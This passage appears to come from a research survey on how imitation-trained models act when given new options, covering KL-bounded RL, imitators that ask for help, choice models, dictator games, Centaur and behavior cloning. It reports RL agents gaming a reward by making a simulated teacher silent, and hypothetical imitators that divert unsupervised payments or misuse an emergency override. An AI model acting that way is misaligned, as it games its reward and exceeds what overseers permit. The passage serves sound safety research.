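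The design of the agent's network kept the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral's predictions for the teacher within a fixed budget per episode. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student's replies then tended to be empty too, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more empty lines, so continuing used little of the budget. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. The 10-nat budget was too small for either the spacing change or complete silence, but those agents used almost all of it to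 move toward silence and partly succeeded.

If an agent always behaves in a way that the base model would produce with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the base model is at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats. A divergence of at most 10 nats therefore means that $p$ is at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that such behavior is probably more likely from Mixtral than from the people it learned from. But nobody counted the conversations, and web text may contain many transcripts with missing lines, which would make silence less unusual in the training data than it seems.

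GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it favored the agent with the larger budget, with margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

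When the conversation was twice as long and the total budget stayed the same, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. This happened even though the average allowance per token had halved, which might seem to make an agent more like the base model. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token.

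The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior its demonstrators would hardly ever show, and that an optimizer can find that behavior. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that both Mixtral and their RL training were too weak to show the full theoretical failure. They add that sampling directly from the imitator is fairly unlikely to produce such simple behaviors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what reward can amplify than about what a pure imitator would do with a new tool.

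### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

Once Mixtral's context contained a few silences from the teacher, it predicted more of them, even though the agent had written those silences and there was no human teacher. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model that predicts well can go wrong in this way when it starts to act.

The simplest case has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time. An imitator without this information will also choose each box half the time, so it matches the expert's action frequencies. But if it adds its own choice to the history and predicts what comes next, it gives a prize a 100% chance instead of the correct 50%, because the chosen box in the records always had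 one.

The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it. The imitator's choice has no such cause. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, which they write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$, and leave it out when updating beliefs about the hidden situation $\theta$. Let $b(\theta)$ be the belief before the action. After an expert's action $a$ and an observation $o$, here what the box turns out to contain, the updated belief is proportional to:

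$$b(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

After the imitator's own action, the middle factor should drop out:

$$b(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

An imitator that keeps the middle factor for its own actions treats them as evidence about the box.

The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues modeled a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But an imitator that also counts its own pull as an expert's multiplies those odds by six, so they end up twice as high as before the pull. Imitators of this kind settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of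 20 pulls. With the correction, they ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

The same error could arise with a new tool. Suppose engineers have used an emergency override only after confirming a fault with information the model doesn't receive. A model that gains access to the override might use it about as often as the engineers did but at the wrong times, and then treat its own use as evidence of a fault.

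The mistake also changes how an imitator's actions are spread over time. If the clerk's imitator counts its own payments as the clerk's, its first unsupervised payment determines the rest, so it diverts every payment in one run out of seven and none in the other six. If it excludes its own payments and learns nothing else, each payment has a separate one-in-seven chance of being diverted, and the chance of at least one diversion in 20 payments is 95%. The average diversion rate is 14.3% in both cases, so someone who knows only that rate can't tell whether a few copies will divert everything or nearly every copy will divert payments occasionally.

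Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew. They also describe a remedy, in which the imitator acts during training and the expert then says what the right action would have been. Recorded demonstrations alone can't supply this, because the rest of a record no longer applies once the imitator departs from it. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions would not be enough if the expert's reasons remained hidden.

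Later work has found similar behavior in language-model agents. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents that copy their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, more strongly as the context grows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's past errors in its context lead to further errors, and that showing it only its most recent turns reduces this effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of past errors did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. If models treat their own text as evidence about its author, that would explain these results, since a text full of errors usually has a careless author. A simple tendency to repeat patterns would also explain many of them.

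### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could avoid both problems by learning only from the demonstrator's actions and handing over control when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that does this. It ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses $\Pi^\alpha_h$ assigns:

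$$\pi^{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \Pi^\alpha_h} \nu(a \mid h)$$

If the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

With $\alpha$ at 1%, the clerk's imitator keeps the hypotheses "always honest" and "honest when checked" and drops "careless". The two remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about countersigned payments, so the imitator makes those without asking. On the first unsupervised payment, every action has probability zero under at least one of them, so the imitator is certain to ask. If the clerk then pays the supplier honestly, "honest when checked" is ruled out, and the imitator can make later payments without asking.

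Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each feature at a rate that depends on the client. The imitator began with 531,441 hypotheses about these rates. Clients quit if it became clear that their recommendations weren't following the right rates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps where it had to make one.

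The guarantee requires the demonstrator's true policy to be one of the hypotheses. If that policy's starting weight is $w$, it stays in the kept set forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$, which is 99% for a weight of 10% and an $\alpha$ of 0.1%. While it stays there, the minimum probability across the set can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. If the clerk would divert an unsupervised payment 0.1% of the time, the imitator does so unaided at most 0.1% of the time. The total is at most 0.2% if we include the times when the imitator asks and the clerk diverts the money. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero over time, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely.

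Small excesses can add up over a long run. The paper's main theorem limits their total, so an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator, and an impossible event stays impossible. The limit is loose because, for extremely small probabilities, it shrinks roughly as the inverse cube of the logarithm. If the demonstrator's probability falls from $10^{-1000}$ to $10^{-2000}$, the bound on the imitator's falls only by a factor of about eight. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A supplier who treats an AI's message differently from a clerk's would violate that assumption.

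Cohen and colleagues propose this cautious imitator as the reference point for RL. An agent kept within any finite KL budget of the imitator could never take an action that the demonstrator would never take, because the imitator gives such actions zero probability. They don't know how to approximate the imitator efficiently for large models. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses it keeps, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a hypothesis that matters. Developers would also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the weight on the true hypothesis, and keep a demonstrator available.

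An imitator that can ask for help still needs assumptions about new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an agent that doesn't constantly ask its mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They get a better result when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. New affordances make the second condition harder to meet. Two passwords can look almost identical to a model while one opens a test system and the other a power grid, so the measure of similarity has to reflect what each password does.

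Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, put the theorem on novel situations to good use by designing a reward-seeking agent whose hypotheses allow for a huge loss of size $L$, although its real rewards are never negative. After a simple unprecedented event, a broad-minded Bayesian agent can't rule out that the loss comes next, so its expected score drops and a mentor takes over. If $L$ is large enough, the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required $L$. The agent is not computable, leaves even harmless novelties to its mentors, and might build a successor without the same restraint.

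All these guarantees depend on how the demonstrators would behave. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compare the imitator's behavior with what the demonstrator would do in the same new situation, with the same new tool. If the clerk would divert 5% of unsupervised payments, an imitator that diverts 5% of them satisfies the guarantee. We can't tell from a record of a million countersigned payments without a theft whether the clerk's unsupervised rate would be 0% or 5%. An imitator that asks for help gathers the missing evidence one decision at a time, but only about the demonstrator who answers, and only after the tool is in use.

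## When a new option appears, do people change their choices, and does a model trained on them follow?

Even a perfect imitator would be hard to predict if nobody knew what its demonstrators would do with a new option. Economists have worked for decades on predicting how people respond to new options, because a city wants to know how many people will ride a new train line before the city pays for it.

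### Luce's choice rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a weight, and that people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight:

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose office workers who need a sales figure can email a colleague (weight 3) or search old reports (weight 1), and they choose each in proportion to its weight. They email 75% of the time and search 25% of the time. The company then installs a database tool with a weight of 4. The weights now add up to 8, so the workers email 37.5% of the time, search 12.5% and use the tool 50%.

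An analyst can't estimate the tool's weight of 4 from the old records, which fix only the ratio between the first two weights. The records would look the same whether the tool's weight was going to be 0.04, which gives it 1% of the choices, or 396, which gives it 99%. The rule does predict that the tool takes the same proportion from each old option, so emailing stays three times as common as searching. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If it held, an analyst could estimate the tool's weight from the first few hundred choices made once the tool is available, and keep all the old ratios.

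Luce's rule, which assumes that a new option leaves the ratio between the existing options' shares unchanged, often fails. In a well-known example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a third of the commuters, so driving would fall from 50% to 33%. In reality, half the commuters would presumably still drive, and the two buses would share the other half. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) credits the economist Gerard Debreu with the first version of this objection, in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

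Giving an agent two nearly identical payment tools creates the same problem. If the agent used to pay half of all invoices itself and refer the other half to a person, Luce's rule implies that adding the second payment tool would cut referrals to a third of invoices.

Language models use Luce's rule in their last step, where each token's weight is $e$ raised to the score that the network computed for it. If a developer blocks a token at that step and rescales the other probabilities, the remaining tokens keep their exact ratios. But if the developer adds a tool's description to the instructions, the network recomputes every score, and the ratios can change in any direction. A model could therefore handle the blue bus correctly if its training taught it to, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

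### Forecasting from attributes

The economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize, found a way to calculate a new option's weight from its attributes, such as time and cost. In McFadden's conditional logit model, each person picks whichever option has the highest utility. Utility has a part $v(i)$ that depends on the measured attributes of option $i$ and a part that the analyst can't observe. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take Luce's form with these weights:

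$$w_i = e^{\sigma v(i)}$$

The number $\sigma$ is larger when the unobserved differences matter less.

Suppose a survey shows that every extra ten minutes of travel halves an option's weight and every extra dollar cuts it by a fifth, where an option's share of commuters is proportional to its weight. An analyst can learn this from existing trips because commuters face different travel times and costs. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs $5, while the bus takes 40 minutes and costs $2, so 67% of commuters drive and 33% take the bus. The analyst can then forecast demand for a planned train without any data on train trips. If the train takes 30 minutes and costs $3, its weight is 1.6 times the bus's, and the forecast is 44% for driving, 22% for the bus and 34% for the train.

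Attributes alone don't solve the bus problem, because the blue bus has the same attributes as the red one and gets the same weight. A later version, the nested logit model, allows the unobserved parts of utility to be correlated across similar options. It can treat commuters as if they first chose between car and bus, and then between bus colors.

McFadden wanted to test the method on a kind of transport that was new to the travelers. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway in the San Francisco area, was then under construction. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work once BART opened, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975. Access Magazine (2002) gives the results:

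| Way of getting to work | Share in 1975 | Share in the forecast | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast had put BART's share at about 15%. Officials had based it loosely on gravity models, which treat districts as attracting trips much as masses attract each other. These models counted trips between districts and left out most of what an individual traveler faced, so they were little use for predicting how people would respond to a new kind of transport.

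The rest of the forecast was less accurate than the BART figure. It gave bus and rail together 21.2% of trips, but they got 18.4%. McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. One railway is a small sample, but a method that used attributes came far closer than one that mostly used old trip counts.

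It worked because a train journey is a new combination of things that commuters already weigh against each other. Some new affordances are similar. A faster database tool saves minutes, and the records show how people value minutes. But a tool that let employees move money with no chance of detection would differ from all their earlier options in its risk of detection, which hardly varies in the records. An analyst couldn't estimate how much that risk matters from people who always faced it. McFadden noted that economists have since improved their forecasts of new products by asking people what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations. Language models learn from a lot of text of this kind, which is one reason to expect more from them than from a table of past actions.

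The economist Robert Lucas published a related warning in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. People adapt to the policy in force, so a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. A popular illustration is the gold at Fort Knox. Nobody has ever stolen it, but thieves might try if there were fewer guards, so the record doesn't justify spending less on them. Lucas advised economists to estimate what stays the same, such as people's tastes, and use it to work out how people would act under the new rules. McFadden's method does this for travel, assuming that a new option doesn't change how people feel about the options they already had.

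### Dictator games with an option to take

Experiments on generosity cast doubt on that assumption. In a dictator game, the dictator receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A meta-analysis by Christoph Engel found that dictators give away about 28% on average, and many economists took such gifts as evidence that people care how much others have.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied the options available to dictators. The participants were University of Maryland students, who were split between two rooms with no contact between them. In the baseline, everyone received $5 and each dictator received another $5, any part of which the dictator could give to a partner in the other room. A second version also let dictators take $1 from their partners, and a third let them take up to $5. The fourth had the same options as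 the third, but everyone first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for 30 minutes.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Nobody took money in the baseline version because taking wasn't an option. A forecast of the third version based on that record would have been badly wrong, since at least half of the dictators in the third version took $4.50 or more. The groups came from the same student body, so the frequencies in the third version are a reasonable estimate of what the baseline students would have done with the same power. The claim about what humans would do with power over the whole world lacks this kind of evidence.

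More surprisingly, giving nothing also became more common when dictators could take $1. List's averages imply that nine or ten of the 46 dictators in the second version took the dollar, which leaves about 44% who gave nothing, compared with 29% in the baseline. If tastes were fixed, the new option could draw people away from giving, but it couldn't make giving nothing more popular. A dictator who would rather give $2 than nothing has no obvious reason to reverse that preference once taking $1 is possible. Under Luce's rule, those who didn't take the dollar would have split in the old proportions, with about 56% of all dictators giving something and 23% giving nothing.

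The groups are small enough that the increase in giving nothing could easily be chance. But the fall in the share who gave something is statistically significant, and nine or ten takers are too few to account for it. List's explanation is that people infer from the available options which social norm applies. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks moderate when they can also take. Dictators may also infer from the option to take that all the money is theirs to dispose of.

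*Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) reported similar results from experiments run before List's. In the experiment most like List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley concluded that allowing people to take can reverse their generosity, and that giving in the standard game may be an artifact of the experiment.

People do not always take money when they can. When both sides had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything. The options and possible payoffs were the same as in the third version, so the origin of the money made a large difference. An analyst who knew only that taking had become possible would therefore have forecast these choices poorly.

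The wording of an option also affects how often people choose it. In one set of experiments, dictators had to choose between all and nothing, and researchers changed only the verb that described the choice. The share who chose the altruistic option ranged from 5% when the verb was "boost" to 29% when it was "steal". The name of a tool could therefore affect how often a faithful imitator uses it, even if the tool's function stays the same.

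### Language models and the option to take

To follow people in such cases, an imitation model would have to account for how a new option changes the meaning of the old ones. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, tested whether GPT-4 could do this. They collected the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries and asked the model how 1,000 people from the relevant country would choose. Eight of the experiments let dictators take money.

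GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would give less when they could also take, but it greatly underestimated the change. It predicted that 77.4% of people would give something in the standard game and 55.5% in games with a taking option. It also predicted that equal splits would become rarer, which matches earlier experiments. However, it predicted that people in the taking games would give 17.6% on average, when they had taken 16.7%.

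In the standard game, GPT-4 predicted average giving of 42.4%, about 12 percentage points above the actual 30.6%. With the option to take, its error was 34 points. Part of the increase is due to the wider range of possible transfers, and eight experiments is a small sample. Still, the model was least accurate where the options differed most from those of the standard game. This is discouraging because GPT-4's training text may well have included List's results, published in 2007. Limiting the comparison to experiments available online before 2021 didn't change the findings.

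Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism could come from the training text or from the later training with human feedback. If feedback is responsible, a base model might predict people better than the assistant built from it. *A publicly available benchmark* (2025), by the same three researchers, found the bias again in GPT-4o.

Other researchers have had models play the game themselves, which measures how the finished assistant behaves rather than what it has learned about people. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the standard game and repeated each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, while people keep more than two-thirds on average. When the models didn't split it equally, they tended to give away more than half, although Qwen often kept more than half. People become less generous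 as the sum grows, but Gemini became more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, had ten models play both the giving and taking versions of the game, with 10,000 trials per model. Each trial assigned the model a random age, job, personality type and other traits. Most models' transfers clustered at zero and at half of the extra money. Human choices also peak there but are spread much more widely. Ma concluded that giving a model a human identity doesn't produce human-like behavior. Ma kept only the trials in which a model had calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which was 96% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for the smallest Qwen model. A model that miscalculates an option's payoffs can't be expected to choose it as often as people do.

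Newer models don't all differ from people in the same direction. In 2026 Romano and Tonguc compared ten leading models with people across a range of stakes. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and for the other four the direction depended on the stakes. So even someone who knew the human frequencies exactly would still need to know which model they were predicting.

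### A model trained on ten million choices

General-purpose assistants may be a poor test of imitation, since developers train them to be helpful and not to act like experimental subjects. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built a model specifically to predict human choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and used it to fine-tune Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. The loss covered only the participants' choices, not the instructions or the results of each choice, so this was plain behavior cloning. The training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

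The most relevant test added a third option to a bandit task, in which a participant chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose payoffs are uncertain. Psych-101 includes several tasks with two arms but none with three. Binz and colleagues tested the model on Maggie's farm, a three-armed extension of one of the two-armed tasks, and compared it with unmodified Llama and with a model that psychologists had designed for such tasks. The score is the average negative log-probability of people's actual choices, so lower is better. The last column converts the score into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

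| Predictor | Score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.42 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 54% |
| Psychologists' model | 0.98 | 38% |
| Guessing at random | 1.10 | 33% |

Centaur clearly handled three options, a number absent from its fine-tuning data, while the psychologists' model did little better than guessing. But the situation was not very different from those in the training data. According to a footnote in the paper, Psych-101 contains bandit tasks with more than three arms, so the model had learned from both smaller and larger sets of options. A third arm is also the same kind of option as the first two, unlike the option to take money in a game about giving.

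The test also gave Centaur information that a forecaster wouldn't have, because the model predicted each choice from the same person's earlier choices in the same task. After ten rounds, the text already showed how often that person had picked the third arm, which Luce's rule requires and old records can't provide. A model can also score well here without understanding much about the task. If people repeated their previous choice 90% of the time, a predictor that used only this fact and split the other 10% equally between the other two arms would score 0.39. The participants may have repeated themselves less often, but the example shows why a score of 0.42 isn't enough to tell what the model learned.

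A more direct test would be to train a model only on dictator games that don't allow taking, then add the option to take and compare the model's first choices with those of List's students. The first choice matters most because the model has no earlier choices to copy.

Other results in the paper are better evidence of broad generalization. Psych-101 includes a game in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure. The player makes two choices, and the first affects which second choice comes up. When another experiment replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the psychologists' model. Binz and colleagues also left out all experiments on logical reasoning, yet fine-tuning improved the score on questions based on the Law School Admission Test from 1.92 to 1.65. That raises the typical probability of a participant's answer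 from 15% to 19%. The people in these experiments had no new powers, but the results suggest that learning from choices in some tasks helps predict choices in others.

### Removing the instructions

A team at Zhejiang University investigated how much of Centaur's accuracy depends on information about the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), the team took the four tasks on which the model fitted people best and changed the text in three ways:

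- The first change removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- The second removed everything except the choices themselves, leaving a bare sequence of letters.
- The third replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

With only the letters, Centaur beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks. With missing or misleading instructions, it beat them on all four, and it beat ordinary Llama with full instructions on two. The team concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't truly understand instructions. Xie and Zhu had earlier removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did better than the psychologists' models. But the model might have inferred the missing information from the remaining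 instructions, which is much harder to do from a sequence of letters alone.

The results for the bare letters are good evidence that copying response patterns can produce high scores. Knowing those patterns is of little use for predicting behavior under a new affordance, because a person's sequence of choices contains no information about an option the person has not yet faced.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence. The team reasoned that a model that followed instructions would choose J every time. But Centaur was meant to predict a participant, and the participants never received that instruction. After a few rounds, the text showed that the participant wasn't choosing J every time, so a good predictor should have stopped expecting J. Only the first choice or two could show whether the instruction affected the model's predictions, and the published score averages over all the choices.

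The team also found that Centaur performed significantly worse under all three changes than with the original text, on every task, so it did use the context. The team suggests that the original text may have helped because it resembled the fine-tuning data. In that case the benefit might shrink for an unfamiliar tool, though it might carry over if the model was using the meaning of the instructions instead. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

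Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that Centaur's fine-tuning wasn't necessary for a good fit on the spaceship game. Other language models, without training on the task, came close to Centaur's scores when they could look up a description of how the game works, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that a description can largely replace recorded choices, at least for a game that scientists have written about for years. Da Pelo and colleagues stress that a good fit is no evidence that a model reaches its choices the way people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a related argument, that the model lacks the basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or when the instructions are absurd. If so, a model that chooses as people do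 in familiar experiments can't be relied on to do the same in unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting one choice or generating a whole run

Once an agent starts to act, each new action follows from its own earlier actions, not from human choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore tested Centaur in two ways. They measured how well it predicted the next choice in an existing record of human choices, and they let it play whole games by itself, with its own choices and their results added to the text.

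They explain the difference with a game that has two arms. One arm pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two rates swap without warning. Someone who learns from results will change arms a few rounds later. A predictor that always expects the person to repeat their last choice will be wrong only when the person changes arms. If the person does so once in 100 rounds, the predictor gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. But if the same rule plays the game, it picks one arm and never switches.

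Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices in existing records of the game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it responded more weakly to the swap, and Llama's games looked more like the records. A simple learning formula, not people, produced those records, so the comparison is stronger evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it failed to behave like a person.

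The second game, the horizon task, was part of Centaur's training data, and its records came from human players. Participants have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual human choices about as well as a specialized model, but when it played the game itself, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. In the third game, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur wasn't trained on this test, and it predicted people's choices less well than a specialized model did. When it played, it made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

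Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself and reached a more favorable conclusion. In their simulations of the horizon task, it earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But they compared the distributions of rewards and of an exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the model chose the better arm as the remaining choices ran out. A model can match people overall and still respond differently when its situation changes, and that response is the more important measure for a new affordance.

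Individual runs of the swapping game also differed more than their average suggests. In some, Centaur chose the first arm every time, long after it stopped being the better one. In others, it switched between the arms almost at random. Always choosing the first arm could come from the mistake Ortega and colleagues described, in which an imitator treats its own actions as evidence, or from a tendency to repeat whatever is frequent in the prompt.

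## What happens to cloned robots and game players when their bodies or actions change?

Centaur predicted people's choices better than it made its own, and engineers have long seen the same gap between prediction and action in cloned robots and game players. When a cloned policy steers a car or a game character, its actions also determine which situation it faces next. These systems are useful for studying new affordances because a designer can change a leg, a wall or the list of available keys and measure what the policy then does.

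### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy runs for $T$ steps, receives a penalty of at most 1 per step, and makes a mistake with probability $e$ in the situations its demonstrator met. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the classical result that the policy's total penalty can exceed its demonstrator's by up to $T^2e$. The gap can grow with the square of $T$ because a mistake can lead to a situation missing from the demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely.

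A cloned driver with $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ would make one mistake per run on average if mistakes had no lasting effect. If instead the first mistake puts the car on the grass, which appears in none of the records, and every later step is wrong too, the car leaves the road in 63% of runs and the average run has 37 wrong steps. Doubling the run to 200 steps roughly triples the average, to 114. For the shorter run, the classical bound is 100 wrong steps, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing.

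The bound is much lower if the policy learns to act well in the situations it reaches by itself:

$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,T\,e$$

Here $e$ is the error rate in those situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers, the bound is 1 if a mistake adds cost only on the step where it occurs, and 5 if getting back on the road takes five steps. If a mistake cannot be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

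To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer trains a policy, runs it, asks the demonstrator for the right action in every situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. DAgger still works after a robot gets a new tool, but only if the demonstrator knows what to do with that tool.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a later, more favorable analysis of plain cloning trained with the log loss. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, this loss in effect limits the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. If that chance is 1%, the clone makes at most 1 extra mistake on average in a 100-step run, even if it gets every step after the departure wrong. The average number of extra mistakes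 then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The result requires the candidate policies to include the demonstrator's, and the clone to use the same parameters at every step. For demonstrators who act partly at random, as people do, growth with $T^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

Cloning is harder for robots because joint angles and forces vary continuously, so a clone never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof for such systems covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time, with at most a fixed amount of noise. Developers commonly reduce the error by having the policy commit to several actions at once (action chunking)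 or by collecting demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations.

All these results assume that the world responds to the clone's actions as it did to the demonstrator's. A new arm or a heavier tool breaks that assumption. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) drops the assumption and allows the response to change in any way, but it also lets the policy stop and accounts for that option in the policy's score. The option to stop resembles the way the imitators ask for help when their hypotheses disagree.

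### Learning frequencies without the reasons

A clone can have a very low error rate on the records and still have learned the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that receives an image of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

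Suppose the driver in the records brakes 100 times, for 50 frames each time, and the light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. The rule "brake when the light is on" correctly predicts 4,900 of the 5,000 braking frames, missing only the 100 in which the driver reacted to something on the road. When a clone that follows this rule drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone never brakes. The frequency of braking given the light was accurate, but the light was an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

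To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, they drew it as a small number in the corner of the screen. With the number visible, the clone predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. Their paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path:

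| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the other measures were consistent with them. The policy that predicted drivers better drove about half as far.

De Haan and colleagues corrected the confusion by experiment. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then tested different subsets and used the scores to find which inputs mattered. In two of the control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. It would have been impossible to identify them from the demonstrations alone, because the misleading input fitted the demonstrations just as well.

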